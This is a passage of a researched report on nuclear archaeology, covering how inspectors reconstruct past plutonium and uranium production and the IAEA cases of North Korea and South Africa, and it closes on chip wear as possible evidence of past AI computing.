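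To estimate total plutonium production from samples, inspectors would first measure several points along one fuel channel and calculate its average fluence. They would then use a simulation of the whole core to estimate the fluence in every other channel. In the NRX model, a fluence of 4 × 10^22 neutrons per square centimetre in one ring of channels implies between 2.2 × 10^22 and 6.4 × 10^22 in the other rings, and a lifetime production of 264 kilograms of plutonium. At roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, producing that much would take about 17 years at NRX's full power of 42 megawatts.

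Each channel gives an estimate of the total, and averaging several reduces the random error. But all the estimates depend on the same simulated core, so a mistake in the simulation would shift them together. Gasner and Glaser say only a field test could establish the accuracy, and they cite 3 to 7 per cent for graphite reactors. If heavy-water reactors could match that, the uncertainty on 264 kilograms would be 8 to 18 kilograms, enough for about two to four weapons at 5 kilograms each.

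In November 2021, a team from the US National Nuclear Security Administration used a purpose-built Canadian tool to cut metal samples from pipes inside the closed NRX reactor (NNSA, 2021). This showed that sampling is practical, but the announcement describes a training exercise and gives no plutonium estimate to compare with Canada's records. The method is also weaker for reactors that have had accidents like the partial melting of NRX's core in 1952, because any part installed afterward can record only the later years.

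### Uranium-234 in enrichment tails

Enrichment plants have no neutron flux to reconstruct. Fetter proposed that inspectors examine their tails instead. The amount of uranium-235 in the tails is not enough, because uranium is conserved whatever the plant makes:

product × (product enrichment − feed enrichment) = tails × (feed enrichment − tails enrichment)

This equation gives Fetter's figures for 1,000 kilograms of tails at 0.2 per cent. With natural uranium (0.711 per cent) as the feed, the right-hand side is the same for every product. Dividing it by 93 − 0.711 gives 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and dividing it by 3 − 0.711 gives 220 kilograms of reactor fuel.

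A third isotope, uranium-234, lets inspectors tell these two cases apart. It makes up about 0.0054 per cent of natural uranium. Each stage of an enrichment plant sends slightly enriched uranium up the chain and slightly depleted uranium back down. Where two streams meet, designers match their uranium-235 content, because mixing unequal streams wastes the work of separating them. They cannot also match the uranium-234 content, because uranium-234 is lighter and separates faster. The stream coming down therefore contains less of it than the stream it joins. Weapons-grade uranium requires a much longer chain above the feed point than reactor fuel does, and a longer chain leaves less uranium-234 in the tails.

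In an ideal plant, the relationship follows from a quantity H that balances across the plant just as mass does:

M_f H_f = M_p H_p + M_t H_t, where H = y × [x / (1 − x − y)]^(−5/3)

M is the mass of uranium, x is its share of uranium-235 and y is its share of uranium-234. The letters f, p and t stand for feed, product and tails. An inspector who knows the composition of the feed and has measured the tails can solve for the enrichment of the product. The table gives Fetter's results for tails with 0.2 per cent uranium-235, and its last column compares each value with weapons-grade production.

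| Uranium-235 in the product | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) | Excess over weapons-grade production |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.19 | 12% |
| 4% | 7.02 | 10% |
| 20% | 6.52 | 1.8% |
| 60% | 6.42 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 6.405 | – |

The values for reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium differ by about 10 per cent, which a mass spectrometer can easily detect. Above 20 per cent enrichment, the values are so close together that a small error in the measurement or the assumed feed greatly changes the result.

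The main difficulty is that the concentration of uranium-234 in the feed differs from mine to mine. Uranium-234 comes from the decay of uranium-238, and groundwater can carry away some of the intermediate elements. Fetter put the variation at more than 10 per cent, as large as the difference inspectors are looking for. A plant that made reactor fuel from ore low in uranium-234 could therefore leave the same tails as one that made weapons-grade uranium from ore with more uranium-234.

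### Sharp's test cases

Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, simulated how accurately inspectors could in practice estimate a plant's production from its tails. The easiest case is a small plant with known feed and all its tails available. If inspectors measure those tails to within 0.1 per cent, they can calculate the amount of product per unit of tails to within 1 per cent for reactor fuel and 13 per cent for 90 per cent enriched uranium.

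If inspectors don't know the feed, they can assume a middle value for its uranium-234 content and calculate roughly how enriched the plant's product was. Sharp simulated 5,000 sets of tails and classed anything above 10 per cent enrichment as highly enriched. The test's accuracy depended on how much the uranium-234 content of natural uranium varies. With the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's range of 50 to 59 parts per million, the test wrongly classed about a quarter of the reactor-fuel cases as highly enriched and missed about a quarter of the weapons-grade cases. With a narrower range of 51 to 54, taken from a study of ore from many mines, it made no mistakes. Ore samples or purchase records that narrowed the range for a particular plant would have the same effect.

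Inspectors can also check the total weight of the tails. A plant with a given enrichment capacity produces more tails in a year when it makes reactor fuel than when it makes weapons-grade uranium. If inspectors know the capacity to within 10 per cent and the yearly weight of tails exactly, they can tell the two cases apart. If the weight is also uncertain by 10 per cent, the ranges expected for the two cases overlap. Sharp estimates that inspectors would need to know the weight to within about 5 per cent to catch 95 per cent of weapons-grade production with 5 per cent false alarms. A state can't cheat on this test by hiding tails, because a lower weight makes reactor-fuel production look like weapons production.

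To work out the yearly weight, inspectors need to know when each container was filled. Uranium leaves the plant free of its decay products, which then build up at a known rate, so their concentration gives the age of the tails. For a 20-year-old programme, Sharp expects that inspectors could estimate the average age of a tank's contents to within about a week if they can extract a sample containing both the uranium and its decay products. When Sharp wrote, nobody had developed a technique for extracting such a sample.

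Tails are much harder to use for verifying large programmes. The two American plants that made most of the country's highly enriched uranium took in partly enriched uranium from a third plant at Paducah, which had often processed uranium from reactors. Plants sometimes withdrew several products at once, which gives the tails an intermediate composition. The United States later fed more than half of the relevant tails at Paducah back through the plant to recover more uranium-235, and both superpowers used depleted uranium in munitions. In 2008 the United States finished building two plants to convert its remaining half a million tonnes of tails into a more stable oxide. Conversion leaves the uranium isotopes unchanged but is likely to remove the decay products that inspectors need for dating. Sharp concluded that tails could not verify either country's total.

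### Whether a state could hide the tails

Sharp considers how a state with a small enrichment plant might conceal enough uranium for a weapon. The state could hide a year's tails and claim that the plant had been shut down, but dating the remaining tails would expose the gap, and the state would also have to rewrite its electricity and feed records. If it instead claimed to have made reactor fuel that year, it would have to explain why several tonnes of fuel were missing.

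It could also disguise tails from weapons-grade production by mixing two parts of them with one part of tails from enrichment to 1 per cent. By Fetter's figures, these contain 6.4 and 8.27 parts per million of uranium-234 respectively, and the mixture contains 7.0, which matches tails from making 4 per cent reactor fuel. Mixing increases the weight of the tails by half, and it gives a misleading date unless both parts are the same age.

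A diversion would be hardest to detect if it were slow, with the state under-reporting production slightly every year and removing a matching share of the tails. Sharp calculates that if inspectors know the plant's capacity to within 10 per cent, the state could take about 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, or 35 kilograms in seven years. He considers this well short of the 55 kilograms he assumes for one weapon in this scenario, but he uses 25 kilograms elsewhere in the paper. Göttsche puts the minimum for a moderately sophisticated weapon at 12 to 15 kilograms. By either of the lower figures, 35 kilograms would be enough for a weapon.

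Sharp thinks that concealment is possible but "certainly not easy". Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, call hiding waste containers trivially easy. By Fetter's ratio, making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 4.5 tonnes of tails, which would fit in one large American container that holds 12 to 14 tonnes. Sharp argues that it is hard to make all the other records agree, so his conclusion depends on inspectors having those records and the state not having prepared them in advance.

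The method has therefore lagged behind its plutonium counterpart. In a conference abstract in the German Physical Society's session programme *Nuclear Archeology* (2025), Schalz and Göttsche attribute this partly to the variation in uranium-234. They propose studying a country's reactors and enrichment plants together, so that measurements of reactor waste could indicate how much uranium-234 the country's natural uranium contained. They are testing the idea on a model of part of the Russian military programme.

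### Radiation damage in plastic seals

Connick and colleagues look for evidence in the gaskets of enrichment plants. These plants process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and many of their pipe joints have gaskets made of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. Uranium atoms in the gas occasionally decay and emit alpha particles, which are fast helium nuclei. These penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules into shorter ones. Shorter molecules crystallise more readily, so damaged PTFE gives off more heat when it recrystallises after being melted. A calorimeter can measure this heat.

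Most of the alpha particles come from uranium-234, which decays much faster than the other isotopes. It emits about 85 per cent of them in uranium enriched to 4 per cent and 97 per cent in weapons-grade uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-234 along with uranium-235, so the same quantity of gas causes more damage when it is more enriched.

The team tested the idea by using a particle accelerator to fire helium nuclei into thin PTFE film, at doses similar to those a gasket would receive in a centrifuge plant. It took 10 to 20 measurements at each dose, then fitted a curve to the results to estimate the heat that PTFE would release after a year of exposure to uranium at different enrichments.

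| One year of exposure to | Heat released on crystallising (joules per gram) |
|---|---|
| No uranium | 18.9 |
| 5% enriched uranium | 20.5 |
| 20% enriched uranium | 22.9 |
| 90% enriched uranium | 27.3 |

The differences were statistically clear, even though unirradiated PTFE varies from piece to piece. An inspector would not have an unused piece of the same gasket, but could compare the surface with plastic deeper than 20 micrometres, which alpha particles don't reach. To test this, the team cut irradiated samples into slices about 1 micrometre thick and measured them separately. The outer slices released about 30 joules per gram and the deeper ones about 12, though the faster cooling in this test lowers all the values. The depth profile could also expose a forgery, because an accelerator beam from one direction leaves a different pattern from a gas that emits particles in every direction.

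A single gasket can't show whether a plant made a little highly enriched uranium or a lot of reactor fuel. Connick and colleagues calculate that uranium enriched to 90 per cent would do the same damage as about 280 times as much uranium enriched to 5 per cent. Samples from other points in the plant can resolve the ambiguity, and the team expects that N samples could distinguish up to N − 1 production campaigns with different enrichments.

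Converting the damage into kilograms of uranium would be harder. The team's formula for the dose depends on the pipe's diameter and the gas's density and isotopes, but not on how fast the gas was moving. A gasket would therefore suffer as much damage from a month beside still gas as from a month beside flowing gas. Inspectors would need to know the plant's layout and flow rates to calculate its output, and they would have to establish that nobody had changed the gaskets. The experiments used helium beams on new film, so the method still needs a test on gaskets from a plant whose production is known, where heat, corrosive gas and decades of ageing might also have changed the plastic.

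### Reprocessing waste and Bayes' rule

Extracting plutonium from spent fuel leaves highly radioactive waste containing dozens of elements that formed in the reactor. The waste often stays in storage tanks for decades and can outlast the reactor. Its composition depends mainly on the fuel's burn-up and its cooling time, the time since the fuel left the reactor. Burn-up indicates how much plutonium each kilogram of fuel contained and how suitable that plutonium was for weapons. Low burn-up gives the purest plutonium-239.

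A reactor physics program can calculate what waste a given history would produce, but inspectors have to infer the history from the waste. Several histories may fit the measurements about equally well, especially if waste from different years is in the same tank. Inspectors can use Bayesian inference, which Rademacher and Göttsche applied to graphite, to estimate how probable each history is.

It starts with a prior, which is the probability that the inspector gives to each history before measuring the waste. The prior can come from a declaration, satellite images or the physical limits of the reactor. The likelihood is the probability of getting the actual measurements if a particular history were true, taking into account errors in the laboratory and the reactor model. The posterior is the probability of each history once the inspector has combined the two. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

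posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, the analyst scales the results so that the probabilities of all the histories add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two histories are possible. The inspector considers history A, which the declaration supports, three times as probable as history B. A certain isotope ratio in the waste should be 1.00 under history A and 1.10 under history B. The laboratory measures 1.08, with a standard error of 0.05.

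| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 75% | 25% |
| Predicted ratio | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Relative likelihood of measuring 1.08 | 0.278 | 0.923 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.209 | 0.231 |
| Posterior | 47% | 53% |

The likelihoods come from the bell curve, with the measurement 1.6 standard errors from A's prediction and 0.4 from B's. This measurement reduces the probability of A, the declared history, from 75 to 47 per cent. If a second, independent ratio favoured B equally strongly, the probability of A would fall to 21 per cent. No measurement can raise the probability of a history whose prior is zero, so an inspector should be slow to rule any history out.

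In a real case, burn-up and cooling time can take any value within a range, which gives too many combinations to check one by one. Analysts therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a computer moves step by step through the possible histories and visits the more probable ones more often. The share of visits to each group of histories approximates that group's posterior probability.

### A declared and an undeclared campaign

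Göttsche's example is a state that declares one plutonium production campaign and hides another. The declared campaign, ten years ago, made plutonium with 92 per cent plutonium-239 from fuel with a burn-up of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram. The hidden campaign, thirty years ago, made plutonium with 96 per cent plutonium-239 at a burn-up of 0.8. The state mixed the waste in one tank, 40 per cent of it from the declared campaign and the rest from the hidden one. Göttsche simulated the waste with a model of an American production reactor at Savannah River and assumed an error of 5 per cent in each measurement.

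There are five unknowns: two burn-ups, two ages and the mixing proportion. Göttsche used five isotopes, including strontium-90 and caesium-137, which lose half their atoms in about 30 years, and the stable isotopes molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142. He first ran the calculation without using the declaration, allowing any burn-up from 0 to 3 and any age up to 50 years, and recovered all five values. He then assumed that the declaration was accurate about the campaign it listed, and limited that campaign to a burn-up of 1.7 to 1.9 and an age of 9 to 11 years. This reduced the uncertainty about the hidden campaign by roughly 30 to 50 per cent.

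A state that tells the truth about one campaign therefore makes it easier for inspectors to reconstruct the one it left out. However, the calculation assumed that the tank contained waste from two campaigns, which a real inspector would have to discover.

Wider tests were less successful at low burn-up. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) simulated 190 mixtures of waste from two batches of fuel, with an assumed error of 10 per cent. The method usually worked if at least one batch had a high burn-up, as in a power station. It mostly failed if both were at 3 megawatt-days per kilogram or below, the range used in weapons programmes. The tests allowed burn-ups of up to 50, a much wider range than Göttsche's, and used isotope ratios that vary only weakly with burn-up when it is low. The calculation could still show that the burn-up was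 low. In separate tests on unmixed waste, it identified which of three reactor types the waste came from in 598 of 600 cases.

### The simulated tank in North Korea

*Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) studies a harder and more realistic case. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel. North Korea may have replaced all of it in 1989 or left it in place until 1994, so by 2018 the reactor had discharged either six or five full loads. The simulation puts the waste from every load into a single tank. The burn-ups are very low, about 0.2 to 0.7 megawatt-days per kilogram.

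The team chose eight ratios of barium, cadmium, europium, gadolinium and samarium isotopes that respond to small differences at low burn-up, and assumed a 5 per cent error in each. Five loads have ten unknowns, a burn-up and a cooling time for each, so the eight ratios can't determine them all without information from the prior. The team tried three sets of priors on the five-load history.

With wide priors, the posterior for burn-up peaked clearly at the true value for all five loads. The posteriors for cooling time were almost as flat as the priors, so the calculation could not recover those times, probably because most of the isotopes in the eight ratios are stable. Göttsche's example, which did recover ages, relied on isotopes that decay within decades. An inspector with only these eight ratios might learn how heavily North Korea had used each load of fuel but not when it had unloaded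 the fuel.

With realistic priors, based on what outsiders already know from satellite images and other sources, the measurements added little. The burn-up estimate had a clear peak only for the load from 1986 to 1994, and a small one for the most recent load. For the load from 2005 to 2007, the prior already limited burn-up to between 0.22 and 0.31. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that is 11 to 15.5 kilograms of plutonium for the whole core. The waste measurements could not narrow this range, which spans nearly one weapon's worth. Jung and colleagues interpret the flat result as confirmation that the measurements are consistent with the prior. That would help to support an honest declaration, but a false one within the same range would also pass.

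In the third test, the team deliberately set the prior burn-up ranges too high to include the true values. The posteriors bunched up against the lower limits, which would tell an inspector that the true burn-up was lower than assumed. A state hiding plutonium would be more likely to declare a burn-up that was too low. The posterior should then bunch up against the upper limit, but the team did not simulate that case.

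Jung and colleagues compared a five-load model with a six-load model to find out how many loads were in the tank. They tested how well each model could predict each isotope ratio from the others. The correct model scored better in both simulated histories. This addresses the main weakness of Göttsche's example, but the test covered only two simulated tanks and only complete unloadings of the core.

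### Tests on real fuel

All of these results come from simulated waste, and most relied on the same kind of computer model to generate the measurements and to interpret them. Real samples would differ from the model in ways that the assumed error might not cover. Figueroa and Goettsche began small-scale tests on real material in *Nuclear Archaeology Based On Measurements Of Reprocessing Waste* (2021), using the SFCOMPO database of spent-fuel measurements and samples of reprocessing liquid that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had measured in Karlsruhe.

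Jung has reported what he calls the first steps towards validating the method. According to his abstract in DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), he used SFCOMPO data to correctly reconstruct the operating parameters of a Magnox reactor, the type used at Trawsfynydd, and a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in nuclear power stations.

SFCOMPO contains measurements of spent fuel, so these tests did not require separating the histories of several loads in one tank. The simulations also assume that a sample represents the whole tank, but Göttsche points out that some American waste is sludge, or has stuck to corroded steel in places that are hard to reach. European waste is in a different chemical form and is easier to measure. A convincing test would use mixed waste from a reprocessing plant with good records, and the analysts would not see those records until they had made their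 estimate. Nuclear Electric withheld records in this way at Trawsfynydd.

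## What happened when states' past production was checked

At Trawsfynydd, PNNL tested its method on an operator with nothing to hide. In the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check declarations from two states that had concealed part of their nuclear work, North Korea and South Africa. The IAEA monitors states that have joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Each of these states must declare its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that the declaration is correct (the listed material exists as described) and complete (the state has left nothing out).

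### North Korea's plutonium

Göttsche recounts the case of North Korea's 1992 declaration in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. The government reported a single reprocessing campaign, in 1990, which had extracted 84 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. It said the other rods from the first load were still in the Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors examined the plutonium and sampled the reprocessing waste.

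They compared the declared plutonium with the waste using plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Its share of the plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Reprocessing always leaves a little plutonium in the waste, but it is a chemical process and cannot separate plutonium isotopes. Plutonium and waste from the same campaign should therefore contain the same share of plutonium-240. The declared plutonium contained 2.4 per cent, and the plutonium in the waste about 2.25 per cent.

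The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, in kilogram quantities, which means at least ten times the 84 grams. The extra plutonium could have come from more of the Yongbyon fuel, a Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or both.

The inspectors could not work out the amount of undeclared plutonium. The waste reading was an average of declared plutonium, which contained 2.4 per cent plutonium-240, and undeclared plutonium, which contained a lower, unknown percentage. If that percentage was 2.2, undeclared plutonium made up three-quarters of the plutonium in the waste. If it was 2.0, the share was only three-eighths. Even with the right share, inspectors would still need to know how much plutonium reprocessing had recovered from each batch, because the reading covered only what was left in the waste. Göttsche notes that the IAEA measured too few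 isotopes to reconstruct separate campaigns. It remains uncertain whether North Korea replaced the reactor's whole core in 1989, so Jung and colleagues had to simulate the waste from two different histories.

A single inconsistent ratio was enough to show that the declaration was false. Two matching readings would have shown only that the sampled waste could have come from the declared plutonium. Waste from another campaign might still have been in a tank that nobody sampled.

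### South Africa's uranium balance

In South Africa the IAEA had the harder task of establishing that a declaration was complete. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons from highly enriched uranium and made the core of a seventh. By September 1991 it had dismantled them, melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that had enriched it. South Africa included this uranium in the inventory it gave the IAEA that October but did not mention the weapons.

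South Africa's highly enriched uranium all came from one pilot plant, so the IAEA had to find out whether the plant had made more than the inventory listed. Safeguards agreements required states to keep records for only five years, but according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors obtained accounting books, operating logs, registers of the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and figures for its electricity use since 1980. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that by September 1993 they had examined many thousands of records and carried out more than 150 inspections.

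Kretzschmar's *Digging in the past to pave the way for the future* describes two lines of inquiry. One was a uranium-235 balance, which compares the amount entering the plant in the feed with the amount leaving in the product and tails. The other used the daily logs to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have produced.

The balance depended on the tails. The AEC had measured its enriched uranium precisely but saw little financial value in the tails and had not weighed or analysed them accurately. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives their weight as 370,643 kilograms, in about 600 cylinders that the operators had filled in layers. The uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the plant's life. The AEC estimated the average at 0.456 per cent, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points.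 The resulting uncertainty in the amount of uranium-235 in the tails is

370,643 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

The AEC used the customary margin of two standard errors, which is 526 kilograms. Any uranium-235 not in the tails should have been in the product, so the same margin applies to the highly enriched uranium. Cochran estimated that the plant's highly enriched uranium should have contained about 758 kilograms of uranium-235. The uncertainty was therefore more than two-thirds of the amount inspectors wanted to check.

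The AEC said publicly that this uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran assumed that the AEC would have said "six times" if it could, and inferred that between 88 and 105 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing from the declared stock. He estimated that this was enough for two more weapons of the South African type.

The discrepancy was well within the margin of error, so it was not evidence of cheating. It was also only weak evidence of honesty, because South Africa could have hidden 100 kilograms and the balance would still have been within the margin. The government maintained that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran supported measuring the tails again but pointed out that better measurements could increase the discrepancy as easily as reduce it.

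In the calculation from the operating logs, inspectors at first overestimated how well the plant had worked. Kretzschmar explains that uranium had become stuck in the filters early on, and that the plant had shut down for a time. Cochran describes an accident in August 1979, when the two gases in the process reacted with each other. The plant restarted in April 1980, but operators did not withdraw highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. Inspectors interviewed former staff to understand such interruptions and ran forensic tests to confirm that the documents were genuine.

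### The 1993 finding

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's team had visited two of its sites the year before without discovering what they were for. At Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests, officials told the team that a metal building was an air force store and workshop. They described Building 5000, at the Pelindaba nuclear centre, as a disused facility for reactor experiments. The AEC had used it for experiments on its first nuclear device.

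The inspectors' check of the uranium balance was still useful, because the amounts of uranium-235 must add up whatever a state intends to do with it. But a state can declare the right amount of material and still lie about its purpose.

In September 1993 the IAEA reported that further explanations from the AEC had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. It said it was now "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 balanced and that the plant could have produced the declared amount. This wording leaves open whether any highly enriched uranium was missing. The IAEA had not yet resolved a similar discrepancy at a second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium.

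The records also had gaps. South Africa had destroyed most of the classified weapons documents by the day before de Klerk's announcement. Records of the weapons' highly enriched uranium parts survived, and inspectors could match them with the AEC's accounts. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme received, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal.

### Measuring the waste

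Closing the account took much longer. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes this in a chapter of Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014). Uranium had stuck to the inside of the enrichment equipment, and inspectors could measure it precisely only after workers had cleaned the parts and collected the residue. Tens of thousands of drums held waste from the enrichment plants and other closed facilities. Workers opened every drum, recorded its contents and measured the uranium with a scanner.

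This work lasted well over a decade. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2011 lists South Africa among the states where the agency had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency had checked records first and taken physical measurements where the records left doubts, which was the order Fetter proposed in 1993.

Jodi Lieberman is less satisfied in another chapter of Sokolski's book. She reports that South Africa weighed and analysed the tails cylinders only after IAEA managers questioned the lack of a full balance, and that the measurements revealed much more highly enriched uranium than the inspectors had first calculated. She objects that the government destroyed documents before inspectors could read them, bound former staff to secrecy and never published its production figures. In the early 1990s, the CIA doubted that the declaration was complete, while State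 Department analysts thought the evidence ambiguous and noted that South Africa reportedly kept poor records.

The later measurements resolve Cochran's main objection, that nobody had measured the tails properly. However, the IAEA keeps a state's figures confidential, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion. Heinonen accepts that inspectors are unlikely ever to account for every event in such a programme.

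He and Kretzschmar both give much of the credit to South Africa's cooperation. The government let inspectors visit any site at any time if they gave a reason, and its engineers helped explain why the plant had performed badly. A hostile state could have withheld that help, and the inspectors' overestimate of the plant's output would then have looked like evidence of hidden uranium.

### The American plutonium account

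The United States and Britain have audited their own military programmes and published the results. An important figure in such an audit is the inventory difference, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* defines as the gap between the quantity recorded in the accounts and the quantity measured. The table shows how the difference arises, in tonnes, with figures from the department's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012).

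| Plutonium (tonnes) | To 1994 | To 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used in war and nuclear tests | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 | −7.8 |
| Other removals | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Expected stock | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Measured stock | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The difference fell by 0.4 tonnes because workers recovered plutonium while cleaning out two sites, Hanford and the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. The department attributes much of the remaining 2.4 tonnes to waste that contained more plutonium than the records showed. The best evidence comes from Rocky Flats, which recorded 332.5 kilograms of plutonium in the waste it discarded between 1954 and 1970 and later shipped to Idaho. A joint study by the two sites raised the figure to 1,101 kilograms, because instruments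 in the 1950s and 1960s could not measure the contents of the containers well. That correction would account for about 0.8 of the 0.9 tonnes missing at Rocky Flats.

Estimates of the total plutonium in waste still vary widely. The 1996 balance listed 3.4 tonnes of discards. The department's estimate of all the plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 tonnes in 1994 to 9.7 tonnes in 2009. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary, independent estimate of 12.7 tonnes for 1944 to 2009. Some of the increase comes from reclassifying known plutonium as waste rather than from correcting old errors. The department wrote off 4.4 tonnes after 1994, mostly residues that it had once planned to recycle, and Göttsche notes that the 12.7 tonnes include 3.7 tonnes of known plutonium that the government had not previously classed as waste.

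The choice of waste estimate has a large effect on the balance. Replacing the 7.8 tonnes in the table with 9.7 would reduce the inventory difference to about 0.5 tonnes. Using 12.7 would turn it into a surplus of 2.5 tonnes, which would mean that the waste estimate was too high or that the country had made more plutonium than it recorded. The comparison is rough because the totals don't cover exactly the same waste, but the waste estimates differ by more than the missing amount.

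The production figures are uncertain too. Charles Ferguson, also in Sokolski's book, explains that for decades American accountants took the amount of plutonium entering a reprocessing plant from reactor calculations rather than measurements. The calculations tended to be too high, so the accountants recorded losses of plutonium that had never existed. In 1969, staff trying to explain a loss of more than 40 kilograms flushed out every vessel and sump at a plant and recovered less than a tenth of the missing amount.

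An inventory difference doesn't show whether material was stolen or badly accounted for. If random errors were the only cause, positive and negative differences would roughly cancel over the years. A persistent loss could mean biased measurements, lost material or theft. Even a difference of zero doesn't rule out theft, because a measurement error can cancel it out. The American account for highly enriched uranium has a gap of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, half of it at commercial sites. Ferguson describes an allegation that insiders stole enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs in the 1960s. Sokolski treats the theft as established and writes that at least 100 kilograms went from an American contractor to Israel's weapons programme.

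### Britain's missing records

Britain's first declaration, in 1998, was a single sentence in a defence review. It put the military stock of plutonium at 7.6 tonnes and that of highly enriched uranium at 21.9 tonnes. Uranium that was less enriched, natural or depleted came to another 15,000 tonnes. More detailed histories followed in 2000 and 2006. According to Göttsche, the Ministry of Defence acknowledged that a considerable number of early records had been destroyed. Some of the surviving records contained rounded figures or omitted units, and mistaking grams for kilograms would produce a thousandfold error.

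The British and American governments had good reason to want accurate accounts of their own nuclear material, and their auditors had access that no foreign inspector would get, but the auditors still could not eliminate the gaps in those accounts. A similar gap in another state's declaration would therefore be weak evidence of deception unless inspectors had other reasons for suspicion.

### When a few per cent is hundreds of weapons

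The 2.4 tonnes missing from the American balance are only 2.1 per cent of the plutonium that the country produced or acquired, but they would be enough for 480 weapons at 5 kilograms each. A small percentage error in any very large total, including a country's AI compute, may likewise exceed the quantity that inspectors are trying to find.

A small programme is easier to check, but a few weapons could still go undetected. Göttsche takes a rough estimate for North Korea of 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, with errors of 10 and 20 per cent respectively. At 5 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium per weapon, the combined uncertainty is about seven warheads. He argues that inspectors should aim to rule out a militarily significant number of hidden warheads, since they usually can't rule out one or two. That standard becomes harder to meet as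 arsenals shrink. He suggests that if the United States had 300 weapons left, its material might be enough for 1,000 more, give or take 300.

Better measurements of production would solve only part of this problem. Graphite samples could reduce the uncertainty about how much plutonium the Hanford reactors made, but they can't show how much went into waste tanks, burial trenches or nuclear tests. A dishonest state could declare its production truthfully and exaggerate its losses. Göttsche therefore calls for methods of checking removals, including extensive measurements at waste and test sites. Such measurements may never be complete. Around 2012, when a 17-year project to secure the former Soviet test site of Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan was ending, a survey team found plutonium in five new areas, some of which held enough for a weapon.

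No state is known to have used nuclear archaeology to correct its national account. When Göttsche last revised his article, in 2023, he found no mention of it in any declaration or official report on fissile material. The American exercises in Wales and Canada tested the techniques at single reactors and did not audit either country's total.

Researchers have since begun to practise on a whole programme whose archives are open. Kretzschmar and Göttsche (2023), in *Reconstructing nuclear histories*, used the records of a civilian research programme at Karlsruhe in Germany, which had two heavy-water reactors and a pilot reprocessing plant. Göttsche (2024), in *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives*, examined whether the reactors' operating records could be checked against radioactivity measurements that workers took while dismantling the reactors. This work can show how to handle large,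 incomplete archives, but it cannot show how well the approach would detect a lie, because the programme had no weapons to hide.

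## What wear in chips shows about their past use

Accelerators wear out as they run because voltage and heat slowly change their transistors, and some of the change remains long after a computation ends. Engineers have studied this ageing for decades because it makes chips slow down and eventually fail. Security researchers have used it to detect old chips that dealers sell as new, but working out how much computing a chip has done is harder.

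No published study appears to have tried to infer past AI use from wear in chips. Proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls as examples, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers re-running part of a declared computation and classifying workloads from measurements on the chips. The evidence on wear comes from reliability and security research, most of it on chips other than AI chips.

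### How transistors and wires age

A transistor is an electrical switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel that carries the current, and most ageing takes place in or beside this layer. Chips pair p-type transistors, which are on when their input is 0, with n-type transistors, which are on when it is 1.

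*A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ways chips age.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias temperature instability (BTI) | While a transistor stays on | Charge collects in the insulating layer and raises the threshold voltage |
| Hot-carrier injection | When a transistor switches | Fast-moving charges enter and damage the insulating layer, which also raises the threshold |
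| Dielectric breakdown | Under a strong electric field | The insulating layer leaks current and finally fails |
| Electromigration | While a dense current flows in a wire | Metal atoms drift along the wire until it breaks or causes a short circuit |

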